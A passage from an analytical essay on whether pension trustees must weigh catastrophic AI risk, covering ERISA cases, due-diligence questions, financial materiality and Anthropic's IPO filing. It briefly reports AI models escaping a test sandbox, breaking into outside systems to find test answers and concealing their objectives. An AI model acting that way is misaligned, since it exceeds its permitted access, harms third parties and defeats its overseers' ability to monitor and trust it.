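A court applying that opinion would still examine whether the trustees considered the option sensibly, not whether AI became safer. Walkate and Stewart, who doubt that investors can do much about systemic risks, argue that common climate investing tools, such as emissions accounting and shifting a portfolio towards low-carbon companies, do little or nothing to reduce risk and may create an "illusion of investor agency". If they are right, a fund could use those tools diligently for years, and keep excellent records, with little or no effect on the risk. Similarly, a fund might update an AI safety score for every company in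 its portfolio each quarter without changing anything the companies do.

### *Spence v. American Airlines*

In the most important recent test of process and outcome, a pilot named Bryan Spence sued American Airlines and the committee that ran its 401(k) plans, on behalf of the plans' members. BlackRock managed much of the plans' money and was also one of the airline's largest shareholders. Spence, who thought his plan paid too much attention to ESG, argued that BlackRock used the votes attached to the plans' shares to pursue social and political goals, and that the airline let it.

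Judge Reed O'Connor heard the case in Texas over four days in June 2024 and gave a split decision in January 2025. He ruled for the airline on prudence because that duty requires a comparison with what other fiduciaries do, and American had chosen and monitored BlackRock as was normal in the industry. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*, he called this a "shocking result", because he thought the evidence showed that ESG investing was bad for retirement plans. Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), a law-firm briefing, quotes his accusation that the industry's "powerful repeat players" rig the standard of care to escape liability.

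The judge ruled for Spence on the loyalty claim. He found that the airline had let its relationship with BlackRock, and its own corporate goals on climate change and sustainable aviation fuel, influence how it ran the plans. The airline knew how BlackRock was voting, and he reasoned that a loyal fiduciary would have watched more closely and asked questions. The airline could not defend itself against this claim by showing that other companies behaved the same way.

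O'Connor decided the question of loss later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 30 September. He held that Spence had not proved that the breach cost the plans any money, and awarded no damages. But ERISA also lets a court order other remedies, and he imposed a permanent injunction. It bars the airline from allowing voting or other stewardship for non-financial ends that are not in plan members' exclusive financial interest. The airline must also appoint at least two independent members to the committee for five years. Each year the committee must certify to every plan member that it and its managers pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance", and that they vote only to maximise long-term returns.

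Under those last two requirements, a manager who votes for stricter AI safety could say that she is protecting long-term returns, but she would struggle to show "provable" performance from preventing a disaster that has never happened.

On 10 February 2026, O'Connor refused to reconsider his rulings, clarified the injunction and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million they requested. Willkie noted that the airline might appeal to the Fifth Circuit. As of August, the Climate Litigation Database listed no appeal, and its latest entry on the case was the February ruling.

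Many practitioners found the combination of findings odd. Mondaq's *Viewing ESG and ERISA Through a Political Lens* points out that the airline followed a prudent process and caused no provable loss, yet the court took a permanent role in running the plans. In Bloomberg Law's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*, the ERISA lawyer Josh Lichtenstein calls the decision "very troubling" for large plans, since many of them use managers that have made statements supporting ESG. Other courts need not follow the decision, which came from a single trial judge. But as of February no other court had ruled in substance on how ERISA applies to ESG investing, so cautious fiduciaries will probably pay attention to it.

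### When a whole industry ignores a risk

O'Connor's ruling on prudence makes it less likely that existing law will make trustees think about AI. If prudence means doing what comparable investors do, and almost none of them ask about the safety of advanced AI, a trustee who never asks is prudent. The duty would then apply only after many investors had started asking voluntarily.

Under American law, following common practice does not always protect a defendant from liability. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard warnings in time to stay in harbour, but few tug owners supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A member suing over AI could argue that asking AI companies about safety costs even less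 than a radio did. But the comparison is limited because *The T.J. Hooper* is a shipping case and the use of radios was already well understood, whereas no investor has yet shown that such questions help to predict or prevent losses.

Industry practice can also change. Rissman describes the systemic risk from AI as a new but rapidly growing concern for pension fiduciaries, and some large investors have begun to publish what they expect of AI companies. Each fund that raises the issue with AI companies makes it a little harder for other funds to defend not doing so.

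The loyalty ruling could apply to some trustees sooner, because industry custom was no defence to it. Suppose a technology company owns a large stake in a frontier developer, and the committee running its 401(k) plan avoids asking about the developer's safety record because the answers might embarrass the company. The committee would be mixing corporate and fiduciary interests, much as O'Connor found that American had. The teachers' trustees have no such conflict, so the loyalty ruling would not help a member sue them for never having thought about AI safety.

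### A suit over ignoring climate risk

A case in Washington state tests the opposite complaint to Spence's, that a plan paid too little attention to an ESG risk. Renee Kvek, a former employee of the commercial property firm Cushman & Wakefield, brought a proposed class action in early 2026 over the firm's 401(k) plan, which offered the Westwood Quality SmallCap Fund. She claims the fund is "willfully blind to climate-related financial risks", according to Bloomberg Law's *Cushman & Wakefield Suit Over 401(k) Climate Risks Draws Doubts* (2026).

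Her lawyers, Cohen Milstein, say the fund expressly disclaims any analysis of climate risk, lagged its benchmarks by 17% in 2025 and charged much higher fees than comparable funds. They also point out that Cushman & Wakefield had described climate change as a material threat to its own business and sells advice on the subject to clients. This part of the complaint is about process, because it suggests the firm recognised a financial danger and failed to consider it when handling its workers' savings. The complaint includes the returns and fees to help show a loss.

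On 7 May, Cushman & Wakefield asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nothing indicates the alleged climate risks of one fund harmed any employee, and that the suit looks "flashy" but "fails at every level of analysis" (Bloomberg Law, *Cushman & Wakefield Decries Novel 401(k) Climate Risk Lawsuit*, 2026). It also asked to have the case transferred to another court. Both motions were pending on 14 May, when the firm asked Judge John Chun to pause the exchange of evidence (Law360, *Kvek v. Cushman & Wakefield US Inc et al*, 2026).

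The suit could fail without any ruling on climate risk. Several appeals courts require workers who complain of poor returns to compare their fund with a "meaningful benchmark", a truly similar investment. Ropes & Gray's *Climate Risk Meets ERISA* argues that Kvek relies on broad market indexes and average fees but would need a peer group of actively managed funds that invest in small companies. Law360's *5 Big ERISA Litigation Developments From 2026's First Half* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in that period to hear a case about the chipmaker Intel's 401(k) plan. If the Court adopts a strict benchmark rule, Ropes & Gray expects claims like Kvek's to become considerably harder to bring.

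A similar suit over AI would probably be weaker. The strongest case might be against a company that warns its shareholders about losing control of AI while offering its workers funds whose managers never consider that risk. But the worker would still have to show a loss, and no AI catastrophe has yet lowered the funds' returns. If the funds held many AI shares during a boom, they may even have beaten their benchmarks.

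### Calvello's argument

In August 2026, Angelo Calvello argued in Institutional Investor that trustees already know how to handle dangers they cannot observe directly. When they lend money, they demand audited accounts and *covenants*, promises that give the lender rights if the borrower gets into trouble. When they hire a manager who trades by computer model, they examine its stress tests and its kill switch. Calvello wants them to treat the safety of frontier AI the same way. He writes that failing to ask about a material, foreseeable risk that nobody has examined may be a breach of duty.

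Calvello distinguishes this from "responsible AI", under which many investors already ask about bias, privacy and job losses. Those questions are about whether a company uses its systems fairly and legally. Calvello asks whether a system will do what its developers intend, especially under stress or as it becomes more capable, and whether they would notice if it did not.

His main evidence comes from July. During an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment, reached the open internet through an unpatched flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Two of the three organisations did not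 know until Anthropic told them. Calvello argues that if specialists whose job was to catch such failures found out only afterwards, an outside investor has very little chance of foreseeing them.

These incidents are strong evidence that control failures are foreseeable, but much weaker evidence that the failures are financially material, since Calvello reports no loss to any investor. He also says that asset owners need not settle how likely or how severe the danger is. This is a problem for his argument, because likelihood and severity determine whether a risk is material.

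He could answer that a trustee needs less evidence to justify asking questions than to justify selling shares. Suppose a proper inquiry costs the teachers' fund $100,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping the trustees avoid a 10% loss on the fund's $1 billion in AI shares. Its expected benefit is $100,000, which covers its cost. This supports an inquiry only if the answers could change a decision, such as how much the fund owns or how it votes.

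Calvello wrote his questions for pension funds to ask private equity firms, whose investors see only what the firms choose to share. The same questions suit a frontier developer. Calvello does not say what evidence would count as a good answer, but trustees could reasonably request the following.

| Calvello's question | Evidence the trustees could request |
|---|---|
| What are the controls, and who outside the company can verify them? | An outside evaluator's report, stating who paid for it, what access the evaluator had and what it could not test |
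| How would the fund learn that a control had failed, and how fast? | For each past incident, the dates when it began, when the company noticed and when it told the people affected |
| Who is accountable, and what could the fund lose if the AI harms someone else? | The name of the responsible executive, the company's insurance, and contracts that allocate liability |
| Does anyone have authority to halt deployment, and have they used it? | The policy that grants the authority, and a record of each time someone used it or decided against it |
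| Does the company follow a preparedness framework, even someone else's? | The current text, earlier versions, and any exceptions the company has made |

### The trustees' file

Suppose the teachers' trustees are considering buying $50 million of Anthropic shares, on top of whatever their index funds buy. Their file should begin with why they would buy the shares and how the shares would fit into the portfolio. The stake would be 0.5% of the fund's $10 billion, so the teachers' pensions would be safe even if it became worthless.

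The file should also estimate what the fund would lose elsewhere if the company's AI caused wide damage. A 3% fall in the other $9.95 billion would cost about $300 million, six times the value of the stake. The trustees should record that declining to buy the shares would avoid the loss on the stake but do almost nothing to prevent the losses elsewhere. They might then put more effort into how their manager votes than into whether to buy.

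The trustees should next examine the company's answers and the documents behind them. For Anthropic, they should also ask whether its status as a public benefit corporation, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust's authority over the board, gives anyone the power to stop an unsafe release, and whether that person has ever used it.

A listed company may refuse to give some of these answers. An American securities rule, Regulation FD, generally bars it from giving selected investors important unpublished information unless they agree to keep it confidential. Investors who learn such information may be unable to trade the shares. So the trustees may have to rely on published documents, or ask the company to publish more. If it refuses, they should write down what they asked for and why they were still willing to buy.

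Trustees also need advice from someone who understands AI systems. The fund's usual consultant may know how to value shares but not how to judge the quality of an outside test of a model. The file should state who advised the trustees and what interest each adviser had in the purchase, because a bank that is helping to sell the shares, for example, can't be relied on for impartial advice about buying them.

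The minutes should then set out the alternatives, such as buying half as much or waiting for a year of public accounts, and include the reasons of any trustee who voted against the decision. They should also tie each safety concern to its possible effect on members' benefits, partly to protect against the kind of claim Spence won. A trustee may also fear for her grandchildren, but the financial reasons must be enough to justify the decision on their own.

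Finally, the trustees need a plan for monitoring the holding, since under *Tibble* their duty continues after the purchase. They could review it every six months, and sooner if a model escapes its test environment, an outside evaluator loses access or the company weakens the authority to halt deployment. They should decide in advance what they might do in each case. Otherwise they could record a serious incident without acting on it.

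### A good file that changes nothing

Trustees could do all of this, buy the shares and not contact the company again until the next review, and a court would probably find them prudent. Their decision would be better documented, but the company would be no safer and the teachers would face the same danger.

A duty can easily turn into paperwork, as the aftermath of *Spence* shows. When O'Connor clarified his injunction, he accepted that American could meet the certification requirement by having its managers sign an annual statement, keeping a log of the statements and hiring a consultant to review them. The airline could comply fully without anyone finding out whether a particular vote had helped or hurt its workers. An AI safety duty could produce the same routine, with developers sending every pension fund the same answers to a questionnaire.

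Courts have some defence against this. They can ask whether an investigation was genuine, and a trustee whose file contains unanswered warnings may be worse off than one with a thinner file. Having to write down a reason can also change a decision, because people sometimes discover that they don't have one. But these effects are on the trustees, and the company will become safer only if it wants something from the investors that they are prepared to withhold.

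### Disasters that no court will review

Lawsuits deter carelessness partly because people expect to pay for the harm they cause. Human extinction would leave no court to award damages, so the prospect of paying them gives trustees no reason to avoid it. The deterrent is already weak for disasters that people survive because, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986, people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little incentive to be careful. If an AI disaster cost the teachers' fund $1.8 billion and the trustees had $25 million of insurance, the policy would cover about 1.4% of the loss.

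The law has good reason to judge process, because the outcomes of rare events are weak evidence of how careful an investor was. Suppose careless practices at AI companies create a 1% chance of disaster each year. An investor who never asks about them still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Those ten years would not show that she had been prudent, and a disaster in the first year would not prove that a careful investor had been negligent. Process can also be checked before a disaster happens, the way safety inspectors check a reactor's cooling system.

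A court can also review the process before anything goes wrong. Spence won an injunction without proving that anyone had lost money, and a worker worried about AI might seek an order requiring her plan's committee to investigate. Whether she could sue would depend partly on the type of plan. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court held that retirees with fixed pensions could not sue in federal court over alleged mismanagement of their plan, because they would receive the same payments whether they won or lost. Members of a 401(k) plan are better placed to sue, since their benefits depend on how their investments perform. The teachers would depend on their own state's rules about who may sue.

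The comparison with reactors is also weak because engineers have learned which checks work from decades of faults and near misses, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. A judge could establish that trustees had asked Calvello's questions without knowing whether good answers make a disaster any less likely. Incidents like those of July 2026 are the closest substitute for such a record so far. A judge could reasonably ask what trustees who held shares in the companies involved did after reading about them.

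## Whether catastrophic AI risk is financially material

Premise 3 is that catastrophic AI risk is likely enough, and would cost enough, for a prudent investor to weigh it. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about a company that had publicly denied being in merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude together. This test governs what companies must tell investors, not a trustee's duty of prudence, but the reasoning suits both, because a small chance of a huge loss can deserve as much attention as a large chance of a modest one.

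AI could cost the teachers' fund money in three ways. A company the fund owns shares in could suffer an operational failure, such as a security breach, and have to pay for the damage. AI could cause a disaster that wrecks the economy but leaves most people alive. Or AI could cause human extinction. The financial calculation differs for each, as does what a trustee can do about it.

### Operational failures and liability

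Harrison Rolfes covers Anthropic for the data company PitchBook. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, he described a model going rogue as a real but mainly operational investment risk in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. He thinks the risk grows as AI agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. He expects it to affect investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches and lost trust among business customers.

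Small failures of this kind have already happened, including the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). A trustee has little excuse for assuming that a more expensive one can't happen.

The liabilities so far have been small relative to the companies' value. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it sold shares. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the settlement, and that the company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Trustees therefore cannot know the most that Anthropic might owe.

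In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, says he worries far more about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He thinks what happened to the software company CrowdStrike is a realistic model for how an AI failure would hit a portfolio. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks but passed their old price within a year. A pension fund that kept its shares therefore lost nothing in the end, although someone who had to sell in August 2024 lost a lot of money.

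An AI failure is most likely to be material to a long-term fund if it permanently reduces what a company can earn, for example because a regulator makes it withdraw its main product. If trustees put the yearly chance of such a failure at 5% and expect it to cut the share price by 30%, the expected loss is 1.5% of the holding each year, which is enough to weigh against the growth they hope for. The expected loss also varies between companies, because some have better security and more insurance than others, so estimating it can help trustees choose which shares to own.

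But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $15 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most a tenth of that through those shares. The rest would fall on victims, governments, insurers and other companies, including many that the teachers' fund also owns. Anthropic has warned that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An analyst who considers only what the company might have to pay will therefore count a global disaster as no worse than an ordinary bankruptcy.

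### Disasters that people survive

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-caused disaster that cuts the teachers' portfolio by 40%. The expected loss is 1% of 40%, or 0.4% a year. On $10 billion, that comes to $40 million. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 26%, and the fund's expected value at the end is about 11% lower than it would be without the risk. Trustees have to care about smaller amounts than this. The workers in *Tibble* took their employer to the Supreme Court over fees that differed by a fraction of a percent.

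The average also understates how much the loss would hurt. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), the economist Robert Barro used the last century's worst economic collapses, mostly from the two world wars and the Great Depression, to try to explain why shares have returned so much more than government bonds. He estimated that a typical country has about a 1.7% chance of a disaster each year, with output per person falling by 15% to 64%. Developing an idea that Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988, he argued that shares do badly in disasters, when people need money most, so investors buy them only at prices low enough to promise a high return in ordinary years.

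At the level of risk aversion in Barro's main example, a person whose spending has fallen by 40% values an extra dollar about 7.7 times as much as before. If the AI disaster cut the teachers' own spending by 40% along with their fund, the expected loss of 0.4% would be as bad for them as a certain loss of about 3% a year. State-guaranteed pensions would reduce this effect, provided the state could still pay them.

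These figures support a duty to consider the danger to the fund as a whole. They are less helpful to a trustee deciding whether to own a particular share, because a general collapse would damage nearly everything she could buy instead. She needs to know how much more that share would lose than the alternatives. If the disaster cut AI shares by 60% and other shares by 40%, the AI shares would carry an extra expected loss of 0.2% a year, or about 1.5% after applying Barro's multiplier. A trustee who expects AI shares to beat the rest of the market by more than that still has a financial reason to hold them. And if share prices already reflect the danger, the fund earns a higher return for bearing it.

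Barro's method of counting past disasters can't be applied to AI, because there have been no AI disasters. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a shortage of data is itself a reason to worry more. His argument concerns the *tail* of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. With a thin tail, the probability of a loss quickly becomes negligible as the loss grows. If the chance of losing more than 20% is one in 100, the chance of losing more than 40% might be one in 10,000, and of losing more than 80%, one in 100 million. With a fat tail, the chances of losing more than 40% and 80% might be one in 200 and one in 400. Weitzman showed that estimating a danger from few observations can produce a fat tail, because the odds themselves are uncertain. Under his assumptions, the expected harm from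 the worst climate outcomes has no upper limit and outweighs everything else in the calculation.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this result holds only if people would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of ruin, and that they accept such a chance when they drive to work. A pension fund also can't lose more than it owns. But Weitzman's point about scarce data still applies to the trustees. Their figure of 40% is a guess, and if the tail is fat, a loss of more than 80% could be half as likely as a loss of more than 40%.

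### Extinction

Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that AI kills everyone. If that happened, every asset the fund might own would be worthless, including cash, gold and farmland. The table uses invented returns to show what happens to three $100 investments over one year.

| Investment | Value after a year if people survive | Expected value with a 0.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
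| Shares in an AI company | $110.00 | $109.45 |
| Shares in an electricity company | $106.00 | $105.47 |
| Government bond | $103.00 | $102.49 |

Each expected value falls by 0.5%, so the AI company is still the best investment and the bond is still the worst. A higher probability would not change the order. Even a trustee who thought the world had a 50% chance of ending this year would have no financial reason to sell her AI shares and buy the bond. She could collect a return only if people survived, and in that case the AI shares would have done better.

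If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.5%, a payment due in 30 years is 14% less likely to arrive, while one due next year is 0.5% less likely. This gives the trustees a mild reason to prefer a company that pays dividends now to one that promises large profits in the 2050s. But the pensions the fund owes in 30 years are also 14% less likely to fall due, so the trustees would gain little by rearranging the portfolio.

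A purchase could also matter if it raised the chance of extinction, for instance by paying for a more dangerous model. The teachers' hypothetical $50 million would have been about 0.06% of the $81 billion that Anthropic's offering was due to raise at its final price. Krudy reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) that the company increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and still sold them above its expected range of $70 to $78. If the trustees had declined, someone else would almost certainly have bought their shares.

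Extinction risk hardly affects whether trustees should buy a particular company's shares, but it can be a better reason for stewardship, because votes and talks with the board might change the probability. If shareholder pressure cut the yearly chance of extinction from 0.5% to 0.49%, the expected value of the teachers' $10 billion fund would be $1 million higher after a year. If the fund had 200,000 members, about 20 fewer of them would die on average. Almost anyone would consider that the larger benefit, although only the money counts under American pension law. A fund with no AI shares would gain just as much from the change, but it would have no votes to help bring it about.

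### What prices reveal about extinction

Interest rates are a more promising place than relative share prices to look for signs that investors expect a catastrophe. As the table shows, the risk of extinction lowers the expected payoff of both shares by the same proportion, so their relative price doesn't change. Interest rates, however, depend on how people compare the present with the future. Someone who doubts that there will be a future has less reason to save, so lenders will demand more interest.

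A standard economic model puts this in one line:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the growth in spending per person. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1.5%, *γ* equal to 1 and no chance of extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. A yearly extinction chance of 0.5% raises it to 3%. If AI instead raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be far richer soon would want to borrow against that wealth.

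Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a paper that grew out of an essay they published in January 2023. They pointed out that very good and very bad AI futures should both raise long-term rates. Because long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time, they concluded that financial markets did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction within about 30 years, or else that markets were badly wrong. They also compared countries over time and found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, as the model predicts.

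In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of their economic model, this means investors had lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes less likely.

Fear of a disaster that people survive has the opposite effect on interest rates from fear of extinction. In Barro's model, it makes people save more as a precaution, which pushes down the return on safe bonds. If investors became more worried about both, the rate might barely change. So the falling yields that Andrews and Farboodi found could mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction or more afraid of a depression.

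Investors who expect extinction also have trouble profiting from being right, because they wouldn't survive to collect their winnings. An individual could take out a 30-year loan and spend the money now, but a professional investor can't do that with a pension fund's assets. An investor could also bet that interest rates will rise, but would profit only if other people came to share her fears while there was still time to spend the winnings. Good reasons to fear extinction therefore affect prices much less than good reasons to expect poor quarterly sales.

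The low interest rates of 2023 were reasonable evidence that few investors thought explosive growth or extinction was close and likely. But they cannot show whether investors put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.5% or 0.05%, because that difference would move rates by less than half a percentage point, and a change in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide it.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

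Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic AI risk in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Companies must file an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public, and it must include a section on the factors that make the investment risky.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main sentence on extinction. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, including regulators and other researchers, that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers failed to apply "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". It added that the danger would be greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems, or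 gave them a "high degree of autonomy".

According to *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the sentence is in the "Risk Factors" section, which runs from page 26 to page 120. Carpenter found another warning outside that section, on page 186, that misaligned AI systems could cause large-scale harm through actions their users and operators can't see or understand.

Many reports emphasised the length of Anthropic's risk factors section. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages, compared with 38 in the equivalent filing by SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the section's 69,800 words with 15,600 for Meta. But it also counts 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not known for posing catastrophic risks. Lawyers have good reason to list many risks,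 because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. A long list is therefore only weak evidence that the company thinks each risk is likely.

Months earlier, in February, the securities lawyer Meredith Ervine had wondered how a company would handle this. In *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (2026), she asked who would be left to sue after an extinction. She found that existing filings that mentioned AI's effects on society generally treated them as a threat to the company's reputation. Anthropic went further by naming the risk to humanity, but it also connected the danger to its own business. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could adversely affect our business".

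Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else, and argues that shareholders may eventually have to pay for some of that harm too. His description is fair, although a prospectus exists to inform people buying the shares. This leaves a large gap for a pension fund, because the prospectus can help trustees estimate what a disaster would do to Anthropic's shares but not to the rest of their portfolio.

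Commentators also disagree about how frank the warning is. Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misaligned AI mostly as a routine problem, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both are partly right. According to Mills, no company had told buyers of its shares anything comparable. But the sentence attributes the concern to unnamed people and gives no probability, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports. An investor applying the test from *Basic* could take the magnitude from the sentence but would need another source for the probability.

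Two other disclosures are probably more useful to trustees. Anthropic warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan). If it does, the evidence trustees can ask for will become less reliable as the models become more capable. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). A shareholder who cares only about Anthropic's profits could take that as a reason for the company to spend less on safety.

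Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) rightly suggests that the breadth of the risks makes Anthropic unusually hard for public investors to assess. But because its IPO filing discloses those risks, trustees who buy the shares can no longer plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

### How analysts treat the danger

Professional investors had paid little attention to earlier warnings. In September 2026, after people inside Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill all humans, Peck asked several analysts and investors whether this worried them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, replied "No" and explained that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings.

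Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger might even help AI companies. He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, spending on it will no longer be optional, because companies and governments will need more AI to defend themselves. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute the other shareholders.

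The analysts' job is to compare investments, and extinction is no reason to prefer one over another. An analyst who believed Amodei's 25% could therefore give exactly the same answers as one who thought the whole idea ridiculous, so the answers don't show that the analysts think extinction is very unlikely. Singh's argument also makes sense as a comparison of investments, since a frightening model is probably a capable one, and capable models sell well unless a catastrophe wipes out their customers.

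That excuse does not apply to disasters that people survive. An AI-caused depression would hurt some companies more than others, and shareholders would live to bear the losses. Singh's argument is also weaker here. Fear of cyberattacks may increase sales of AI security tools, but after an AI disaster, a government might shut the seller down. An analyst who ignores such disasters is leaving out something that could affect the value of the shares.

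Investors who avoided Anthropic's offering seem to have had other reasons. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or the company's defences against competitors. Many others bought, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The price suggests that buyers expect Anthropic to be very valuable if people survive, but it provides almost no information about how likely they think survival is.

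### Whether the probabilities are too uncertain to use

A sceptical trustee could reply that a 1% chance of disaster is an invented number, and that multiplying it by another invented number does not produce evidence. She might contrast AI risk with climate risk, which many funds already report on using economists' figures.

Climate economists have estimated the damage from warming, though their estimates differ widely. In 2017, Nordhaus put the cost of 3°C of warming at about 2% of world income. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) that 1°C would lower world output by 12%. Also in 2024, *Nature* published a forecast by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% within 26 years. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result.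 The critics could find the error because the estimate came from records of temperature and output that anyone could check.

Few estimates of this kind exist for AI. Economists can't plot past losses against the capabilities of AI models, because no AI disaster has been large enough to appear in national accounts. Most available numbers are opinions about probability, and they differ far more than the climate figures do. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to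 The Straits Times. If each risk is spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's annual figure is about 200 times the superforecasters'.

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which are closer to what a pension fund can plan for. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at about 2%, and the median specialist put it at 12%. Spread evenly over the period, that is roughly 0.03% and 0.16% a year, well below the 1% in the example above. If such a disaster cost the teachers' fund 40% of its value, the expected loss would be about $1.1 million a year using the superforecasters' estimate and $6.6 million using the specialists'. The true figures could be considerably higher, because both groups made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and the risk may be concentrated in the next few decades. The forecasts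 also leave out disasters that kill fewer people but still ruin the economy.

Uncertainty on this scale does not justify assuming the probability is zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. Some decisions don't require a probability. Banks routinely test whether they could survive a severe recession, without first agreeing on how likely one is. The teachers' trustees could ask whether their fund could pay pensions for two years if share prices fell by 40% and payment networks failed for a month. If it couldn't, they might keep more cash, which would also help in a disaster unrelated to AI.

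For other decisions, the trustees can work out how large the risk would have to be to change their answer. An expected loss of $1.1 million to $6.6 million a year, or 0.01% to 0.07% of the fund, is too little to justify selling a fifth of its index-tracking shares, but it is more than the $100,000 that a proper inquiry might cost. If the trustees repeated the inquiry every year and used the answers to press for safer AI, they would need to reduce the risk of disaster by about 9% on the superforecasters' estimate, or 1.5% on the specialists', to recover the cost. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1%, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, though even that is a lot to expect from one pension fund.

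## Harm to the whole portfolio

Someone who owns shares in a single AI company wants it to spend on safety only if the spending makes the company more valuable. The teachers' fund, by contrast, owns a small piece of every company on its index. If an AI developer skimps on safety and the result shuts down banks, hospitals and shops, the fund loses money on all of them. It can therefore gain from a safety measure that makes the developer worth less.

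### The universal owner

A *universal owner* is an investor so large and diversified that it holds a slice of the whole market and bears the harms one company causes to others. Robert Monks and Nell Minow brought the idea into corporate governance in the 1990s. They pointed out that a pension fund could care about pollution and job training, while the owner of a single company might reject spending on them because it would put the company behind its competitors. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, who developed the idea in 2000, wrote that a universal owner in effect owns the economy and "bears the costs of any shortfall in economic efficiency" (quoted in Gosling 2024, *Universal Owners and Climate Change*).

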